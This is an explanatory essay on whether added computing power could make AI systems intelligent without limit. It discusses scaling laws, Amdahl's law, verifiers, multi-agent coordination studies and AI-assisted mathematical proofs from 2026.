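# Can more computing power make an AI system intelligent without limit?

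## What it would mean to connect an AI system to a supercomputer

The amount of calculation available to AI systems, called compute, has grown enormously since the early 2010s, and much of the progress in AI over that period came from using more of it. A common picture of advanced AI takes this trend to its extreme. Someone connects an AI system to a vast computer, and the system becomes omniscient, meaning that it knows every truth, including all facts about the present and the future. Sceptics answer that intelligence is not magic and that no amount of calculation can replace gathering evidence. Others agree but still expect superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms human experts, even large groups of them, at nearly all intellectual tasks.

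Connecting an AI system to a supercomputer can mean at least five things. The simplest is running the same program faster. A system that needed an hour to write a report would need a minute, and the report would be the same. An operator could also run more copies of the system at once. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that extra copies do not make any single model more intelligent, although a large organisation of them might achieve far more than one could. Or the operator could let the system search longer on one problem, trying more candidate answers or working through more steps of reasoning. This can improve the answer without changing the system.

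The remaining two options produce a different system. Developers could use the supercomputer to train a larger model on more data. They could also let an AI system redesign itself or design its successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

People who argue about AI and supercomputers often switch between these meanings, but evidence for a claim in one sense does not establish it in another. An engineer can use a hardware specification to estimate how much faster a program will run, but not how much better a redesigned system would be.

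### Compute, training and inference

Researchers usually count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Developers use training compute to set these numbers by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce them. They use inference compute to run the finished model each time someone uses it, and need more when the model reasons for longer or runs in many copies. They also need experimental compute to test ideas for better AI.

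One of the largest AI computers of 2026 is Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies such sites through satellite images and permits, estimates that its computing capacity equals that of about 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips and puts its power at 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates one H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on eight-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in training. At its theoretical peak, Colossus 2 could therefore perform about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second. If everyone on Earth did one sum per second without a break, they would need more than eleven thousand years to match what Colossus 2 could do in one second at that peak.

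The figures are approximate. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and warns that a site may serve many users and tasks at once instead of a single training run. For scale, it notes that the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Companies therefore already do what the thought experiment describes, training and running their models on enormous computers, and the open question is what still more computing would add.

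Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less calculation, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that chips deliver about 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year, that spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year, and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. They stress that each factor is uncertain. Algorithmic efficiency matters for the argument because better programs let a computer of fixed size do the work of a larger one.

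### Pinker's case against the all-knowing machine

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets": software modules that hold or acquire knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. He rejects scenarios that treat intelligence as a potion, where an agent with enough of it can solve any problem. People can find food, win friends and bring up children, and computers can simulate the climate or sort millions of accounting records, but these problems require different knowledge. If he is right, more compute makes an existing gadget run faster but does not supply the knowledge needed for a missing one.

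He then compares the imagined AI with Laplace's demon. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one moment, and could analyse this information. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Laplace set two conditions, complete data and the capacity to process them, and a supercomputer helps only with the processing. On the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, the present does not fully determine the future, so even complete data would leave some outcomes uncertain. In 2008 David Wolpert also showed that no two computing devices like the demon could completely predict each other.

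Pinker argues that a real system has to learn about objects and people by engaging with them, one domain at a time and only as fast as events unfold. He says people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, "not by running an algorithm faster and faster". A medical trial with a five-year follow-up takes five years, however quickly a computer analyses the results. Reading the whole internet would not make a system omniscient either, because even a huge data set is finite and Pinker takes the universe of knowledge to be infinite.

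One part of Pinker's essay is out of date. He wrote that AI systems could only map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, in unchanging settings that required no stepwise or abstract reasoning, and he called each of them an "idiot savant". By 2026, as Genewein and colleagues recount, AI systems had constructed a proof that in a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a flow that starts out smooth can break down within a finite time. They had also translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These achievements don't affect the essay's steps about knowledge, which concern how anyone learns what the world is like and would apply to a machine of any ability.

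They do not apply equally to every kind of knowledge, however. In mathematics, a proof checker, which is one example of a verifier, can tell by calculation alone whether a proof is correct, so a system with more compute can propose and check more proofs. Much the same holds for software that comes with good tests. This helps explain why several of the most striking results of 2026 come from mathematics and programming. Pinker's claim about testing against reality is strongest for medicine, social life and most of the natural sciences, and weak where calculation supplies the test.

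Finite data rules out omniscience, but it does not place a ceiling anywhere near human ability, because humans also work from finite data, and from much less of it than a computer can store. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as a grave danger, discuss other limits in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under the heading *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, that extra hardware will not always produce a smarter system, and that capabilities run into bottlenecks, but they deny that any of this makes AI stop near the human level. They note that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans far outclass chimpanzees. The comparison shows that a large gap between complicated minds is possible, but not that more computing power would create another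 one.

### Good's argument about machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect such a gap in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Good and quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

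In passages that organism.earth reproduces, Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to carry out many operations in parallel, even if computers could pulse a million times faster than the brain. He also thought that someone would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his reasoning does not depend on a date.

Pinker and Good disagree less directly than it first appears. Good's argument requires neither the potion nor the demon, only that skill at designing AI be one of the gadgets and that a machine come to have more of this skill than people do. Pinker does address self-improvement. He argues that a machine would have to build its own faster processors, the infrastructure that feeds them and the robots that connect it to the world, which he considers impossible without human help. This is a fair point about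 hardware at present, but human help is plentiful, as the growth of data centres shows, and better algorithms don't require new factories. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have already found faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic operation in these models, and improved circuits on chips in production.

Good's reasoning still has gaps. He compared his machine with "any man", but real computers and AI systems are designed by large teams that draw on their tools and decades of accumulated results. A machine could surpass every individual engineer and still be less capable than the whole industry, unless its owners could run many copies of it. A series of ever better machines may also improve only by a limited amount. If each generation's improvement is half the size of the previous one, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first, however many generations follow.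 The outcome therefore depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next and how long each generation takes, which growth equations can describe.

### What "without limit" depends on

Whether an ability can grow without limit also depends on how people measure it. Many AI benchmarks report the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a system answers correctly, so the score cannot exceed 100 percent. A system that reaches 100 percent may have much more ability than the test can measure, or it may only have mastered that test.

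Chess players use a different kind of scale. On the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. Leaving draws aside, a program that pulls steadily ahead of a fixed opponent passes through these stages:

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
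| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses chess to show how easily a claim about the shape of AI progress can turn into a claim about the choice of scale. If a chess program gains 400 Elo points in each period of equal length, the same games show linear progress in Elo points, exponential progress in odds, and a share of wins that levels off just below 100 percent. The Elo scale has no upper limit, but chess skill does, since no player can improve on flawless play.

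Ord gives a sharper example with reliability. Engineers often record how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake. As the share of correct answers rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, the average number of tasks per mistake rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system became perfect, that number would be infinite, but nothing miraculous would have happened. Ord sees a similar feature in a popular measure from the research organisation METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in hours of human work. An infinite result would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

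Measuring progress in Elo points instead of odds changes how fast it looks, but not whether it has a limit. Elo points are a logarithm of the odds of winning, and if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Switching to a percentage does introduce a limit, because the percentage of games won can't exceed 100.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define a measure of intelligence general enough for any machine. They call intelligence an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is any task or world that a computer program could describe, and it rewards the agent for doing well. The agent's score is its expected reward added up over all such environments. Simpler environments count for more, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very badly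 on this measure because it can only play chess. A crude program that just records which actions brought rewards would score higher than Deep Blue.

This definition fits Pinker's gadgets better than one might expect. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, so a system of many modules can score well if the modules together handle a wide enough range of environments. The weighting is more contentious, and different weights could rank the same machines in a different order. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

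A deeper disagreement is whether ability is the right thing to measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, or roughly capability per unit of input, such as data or compute. By that standard, a system that does twice as much because it has twice the hardware is no more intelligent than before.

On the Legg-Hutter scale, intelligence cannot increase without limit. The total reward from any environment cannot exceed 1, and the environments' weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. Theorists have described an agent, AIXI, that achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run it exactly, however large. Genewein and colleagues explain that programs can approximate AIXI more closely as they receive more compute, which leaves room for improvement above any machine that could be built.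 They add that the brute-force versions of those programs would need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for each equal step up the scale.

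## Running the same system faster, longer or in many copies

Once developers finish training a model, its internal numbers stay fixed, and extra hardware can only change how people run it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task over many steps, on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. About 88 hours later the agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, released the proof with a version that a computer can check. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* gives the company's figure of 10,000 agents. The software developer Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*,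 quotes OpenAI's figure of about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, written while solving the problem. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second would have needed 41 years to write that many.

Genewein and colleagues list what a digital system gains from more compute, and most of the list applies to a finished model. Such a model can read and write faster. Language models, the kind of AI that produces text, already take in several books within seconds. It can also reason faster, either by taking less time over each step or by running many lines of reasoning side by side. A system that runs ten times faster can reason ten times longer before the same deadline. A larger machine can also give the model more working memory, the material it can consult while it works, but how well it uses a very long text still depends on its training.

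Copying an AI system has no close human equivalent. An operator can let one agent study a problem for a week and then launch a thousand copies that all start with its notes, whereas a human expert would have to teach a thousand colleagues. The copies can also read one another's full records. Identical copies could even combine the adjustments to the model's numbers that each derives from its own experience, but this would change the model and so count as training.

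Running a system in these ways also gets cheaper. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million. Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $1,600 after six years. Work that only a rich company can afford today would become common, even if no model got smarter.

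### Amdahl's law

Faster hardware helps only with the part of a job that it speeds up. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and engineers now call the formula Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job cannot go any faster and the rest runs s times faster, the whole job runs 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/f.

Take a job of 100 hours, ten of which go to something that no computer can hurry, such as waiting for a part to arrive:

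| Speed-up of the other 90 hours | Total time | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19 hours | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 hours | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10.09 hours | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | 10 hours | 10 times |

The first tenfold increase in speed saves 81 hours. The next one saves about eight, and everything after that saves less than one.

OpenAI's project had a bottleneck of this kind. After the 88 hours of discovery, GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it. If extra hardware had cut only the discovery time, even to zero, the total would have dropped from 105 hours to 17, only about a sixfold speedup. Reasoning is also partly sequential. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a thousand copies cannot divide one chain of thought among themselves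 as they could a thousand separate sums.

Amdahl's law limits how quickly one job finishes, but a laboratory with a thousand unrelated problems can still work on all of them at once. Engineers can also reduce f by replacing a physical test with a simulation, if they trust the simulation, or by having a computer do a check that used to wait for a person.

### Many attempts and a verifier

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. Anyone who tries it a few times will conclude that it can't solve the problem. But an operator with a verifier can run the model repeatedly and keep the success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.001, the chance is about 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 95 percent after 3,000.

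If a model has a small probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs roughly 3/p attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, so a problem that it solves a tenth as often needs ten times as much compute. If p is one in a million, 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1 percent chance of producing a success. If p is zero, because the solution needs an idea that the model never produces, more attempts don't help. It is hard to tell a very small p from zero, because a thousand failures in a row suggest only that p is probably below 0.3 percent.

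The verifier also has to reject nearly all wrong answers. Suppose that it accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred, and that p is again 0.001. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones pass, so only about 9 percent of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts does not raise that percentage. A proof checker is so valuable because its error rate is close to zero, whereas software tests or a second model acting as judge may let through many mistakes.

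Checking each part of an answer separately can reduce the number of attempts needed far more than checking only the whole. If a proof needs 20 intermediate results and the model proves each one in half of its attempts, it will get all 20 right in a single attempt about once in a million. If a checker confirms each result separately, the model needs about two attempts at each, or 40 in total. This is one reason long reasoning can beat a large number of short guesses. But somebody has to choose the 20 results, because a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the goal.

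### Voting without a verifier

When a question has no verifier, an operator can have many copies answer it and take the most common answer. On a question with two options, a model that is right 60 percent of the time reaches about 75 percent with 11 independent votes and 98 percent with 101. A model that is right 40 percent of the time gets worse with more votes, and with 101 it is right only 2 percent of the time. Voting therefore removes random errors but not misconceptions that the copies share. It also discards a rare insight that appears in only a few of a thousand attempts, which a verifier would have picked out.

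Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent. By a standard statistical formula, the average of N measurements with a correlation of ρ between each pair is as precise as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand measurements are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that figure above ten. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the correlation in place of the fraction of the work that can't be sped up.

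*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems (2026)* is named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull in a group. It uses a small pilot run to estimate two numbers that predict how many agents in a larger team will contribute independent evidence. Further agents still help if one of these numbers, β, is above zero, but if it is near zero, the team has a hard ceiling and further agents add nothing. The paper proposes using the same scale to test remedies such as mixing different models, limiting which agents can communicate with each other, or adding a verifier.

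### How much cooperating agents add

Agents that talk to each other can divide a task, specialise and criticise each other's work as well as vote, but they have to spend effort on coordination. Among n agents, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to communicate, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 1,225 for fifty.

In several experiments from 2026, adding agents began to lower performance while teams were still small. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* reports that teams built on the model Qwen2.5-72B answered 60.78 percent of abstract algebra questions correctly with two agents, 72.55 percent with four and 64.71 percent with eight. The decline persisted when the researchers held constant the length of the text that the agents had to read, so they attribute it to coordination rather than overlong texts. The percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51.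 On a test of that size, the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four questions, so the evidence for the decline is weaker than the decimals suggest.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) found a larger effect. It split the information needed for a task among several agents and compared the team with a single agent that had all of it. Teams of two lost between 15 and 49 percent of the single agent's success rate. On the two harder levels, teams of fifty lost between 80 and 100 percent. The comparison is harsh on teams because every task was small enough for one agent to handle, so an operator would have no reason to split it. It shows how much performance is lost to coordination, but not whether a team could succeed at a task too large for any single agent.

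Total output can also keep rising while each agent becomes less productive. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) doubled a team from ten agents to twenty without adding rounds. Most models completed more tasks in total, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the study's efficiency measure fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, and o3-mini's fell from 95.4 to 46.8 percent. An operator with plenty of hardware might accept lower efficiency to get more tasks done.

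Results also depend on how the operator organises the agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Coordination brought diminishing returns when a single agent already performed well, and teams without a central check tended to pass on more errors. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) is named after Fred Brooks's book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The researchers restricted which agents could communicate with each other and found that this limited the coordination overhead.

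OpenAI's project fits that finding. Its 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs but sent only 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a direct message. The project also shows that the peak at four agents is not a general rule. Most of the experiments with falling curves used older models on short tasks, many of which one agent could have done alone. On a hard mathematical problem, agents can try thousands of separate approaches, and a proof checker can determine which one worked.

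### The mathematics of 2026

Extra inference compute has achieved most in mathematics, where the best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a particular function equals zero, and the answer governs how regularly the prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written.

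No person could read such a proof in a reasonable time, but computers could check it in an afternoon. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checking program accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the statement in their library and that several independent checkers accept every step. They also relied on experts who had vetted the statement, because a checker can't test whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

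Alpöge did much more than start Claude running. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified case, then finding the right setting to try this on the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", with dozens of steps that left an expert in awe. The letter's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI made a related announcement, to 16 November.

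OpenAI's agents worked on the open Millennium problems in September, when the Riemann hypothesis was still one of them. They wrote about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the company announced no proof of the hypothesis. A different model produced a proof two months later, under an expert's direction and after further progress in the field. We can't tell from a single failed run whether a larger budget in September would have been enough, or whether the chance of success per attempt was so low that no affordable budget would have sufficed.

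Human direction played a smaller part in the unit distance result of May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Arranging the points in a grid gives n raised to a power slightly above 1, and the excess over 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the excess above a fixed positive amount, but an internal OpenAI model proved that some can. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives its own version of the proof, with a fixed excess of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

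According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nine mathematicians checked, simplified and generalised the argument. One of them, Will Sawin, saw that a construction with many prime numbers would also work with just one. The proof relies on ideas that earlier mathematicians had developed for other purposes, and is new in applying them to this problem through increasingly complex number systems.

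This was a success for long reasoning. Nan (2026) reports in *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* that even an abridged version of the model's reasoning exceeds 75,000 words. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised earlier OpenAI announcements about them, attributed the result to the model exploring directions that people would have thought not worth their time. Most experts believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to spend months on an elaborate attempt to refute it. A model can pursue such unpromising directions when long reasoning takes little time and money.

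A team of agents using a public model later came close to the same solution. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose what to try next. It produced a 22-page draft with the central structure of OpenAI's solution. So good organisation and more inference compute can make up for some of what a weaker model lacks. However, the researchers picked a problem they already knew AI could solve, an advantage nobody has when working on an open problem.

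The disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 shows most clearly why the number of attempts is only part of the explanation. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. The counterexample has three variables and fits on three lines. It is reversible near every point but sends three different points to the same place, so it is not reversible as a whole. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls checking this "an extremely quick verification", but considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. The coefficients would have to satisfy 1,329 equations, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients. If each of those could take just ten values, there would be 10¹²⁰ candidates to search.

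No supercomputer could check more than a tiny fraction of that many possibilities. Whatever led the AI system Claude Fable to the map must have narrowed the search enormously before any checking began. In the formula for repeated attempts, hardware raises k, but p mattered far more here, and p depends on what the model learned in training. People again supplied the question and much of the understanding. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Mathematicians have since explained in geometric terms why the map works. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

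Williams warns that the ability behind these results may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. He suggests that an AI system might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Ten billion billion curves

Even in mathematics, large searches can stop making progress for lack of new ideas. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent families of solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell, working with Claude, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. In *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, the Scientific American journalist Bischoff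 contrasts the days Claude took with the years mathematicians had spent.

Since then the returns have fallen sharply. Samuel Li, one of the searchers, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported in November 2026. They have found thousands with rank at least 30 or 31, but only three with rank at least 32. Epoch AI set the problem of finding a curve of rank at least 30 in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, and hoped that any AI solution would come from a useful new idea. All the new curves instead come from a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular geometric surface in the right way. Li did find several other surfaces that work about as well, so the search has produced some new mathematics.

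More computing may well raise the record again, but finding more curves will not settle whether ranks have a limit. Each new curve raises the record by a finite amount, and a search that finds nothing more may have stopped just short of the next one. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three record curves, told Quanta Magazine that saying anything about a limit would seem to require "some kind of genuine new idea". Lean could check a proof that ranks do or do not have a limit, so in principle agents could search for that proof instead of for more curves. Lewis Combes, another of the searchers, sees no hint so far that any person or computer has a way to produce curves of arbitrarily high rank.

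## Training a larger system on more data

Running more copies of a model provides more attempts at a problem, while training can raise the chance that each attempt succeeds. Developers first train a language model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If that probability was 50 percent, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 1 percent, the loss is 4.6. Over trillions of tokens, training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower this loss.

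A model can learn grammar or chess by predicting text, without anyone explaining the rules. A model that keeps track of the pieces can continue the record of a chess game better than one that doesn't, and a model that can add is better at predicting the end of a worked sum. Training therefore favours internal machinery that improves prediction. A larger model has room for more of this machinery, and more text provides more opportunities for it to form. Both require more compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

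### What ten times the compute buys

The final loss turns out to follow a fairly simple formula, called a scaling law. The best-known version comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the error from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the error from having too little data. A and B set the size of these errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the error that remains however large N and D become.

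Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 of the original training runs from a published graph and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (N) and about 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), which comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Colossus 2 could do that much arithmetic in under four minutes at its theoretical peak. Compute is proportional to N times D, so a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's level lets both grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times.

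| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.817 |

A loss of 1.974 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. Ten times the compute reduces that number to 6.8, and a hundred times reduces it to 6.6. With unlimited compute and data, it would still be 6.2. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above E, so halving that excess takes nearly fifty times the compute.

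The loss can't fall below E because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "she opened the door and saw a", many continuations make sense, and no amount of calculation can reveal which one the writer chose. Even the best possible predictor, which gives each continuation the right probability, has a loss of E. The estimate of E is much less certain than its four decimal places imply. E was 1.6934 in the original 2022 fit. With the constants from that fit, the model in the hundredfold row would reach a loss of 1.806, which is below the refitted value of E.

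### From the 2020 formula to current estimates

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published an influential scaling law in 2020. Their formula, reproduced in *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026), had no constant term E, so the loss would approach zero as model and data grew. The law also led developers to spend most of any extra compute on model size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that in the 2020 paper, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, developers would then train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

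Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. Chinchilla, which they trained this way, outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little text. The developers got a better model from the same compute just by dividing it differently between size and data, so this is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

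The 2022 paper also had mistakes. Its fitting program stopped too early, and the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. It also put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs. They estimated the exponent at 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, which brings the recommended ratio back to about 20. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the analysis with a different method of reading the graph and finds an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the 2022 paper's. So the advice to grow model and data together has held up. The ratio varies with the data, and some later work finds that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

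Extending these curves far beyond the data creates a bigger problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fit each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Sloppy fitting explains only some of this difference. In an artificial data set, the estimates from two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

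Yet OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of its 2023 model GPT-4 from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Both results can be true because the curve is so flat. In the table above, two models whose compute differs tenfold differ in loss by only 0.035, so a forecast can be very close on loss and still be far off on the compute needed to reach it.

### What prediction error leaves out

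Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake, and it is a poor guide to which abilities the model has, because it is an average over all tokens and most of them are easy to predict. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. Users would notice at once that the model had learned arithmetic, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0046, less than a tenth of the drop from the first tenfold increase in compute.

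Smooth progress can also look sudden when a task has many steps. If a task takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task in 4 percent of attempts. At 97 percent per step it succeeds 40 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 74 percent. Genewein and colleagues mention research suggesting that at least some apparent leaps in ability come from the choice of measure. A developer could explain a leap this way afterward, but to predict one they would need to know how accuracy on each kind of step depends on compute, and the overall loss does not contain this information.

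Researchers have therefore tried to measure ability directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D increases, reaching 50 percent when C equals D. Because different models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a model from 2023 and one from 2025 can be compared even if they never took the same test.

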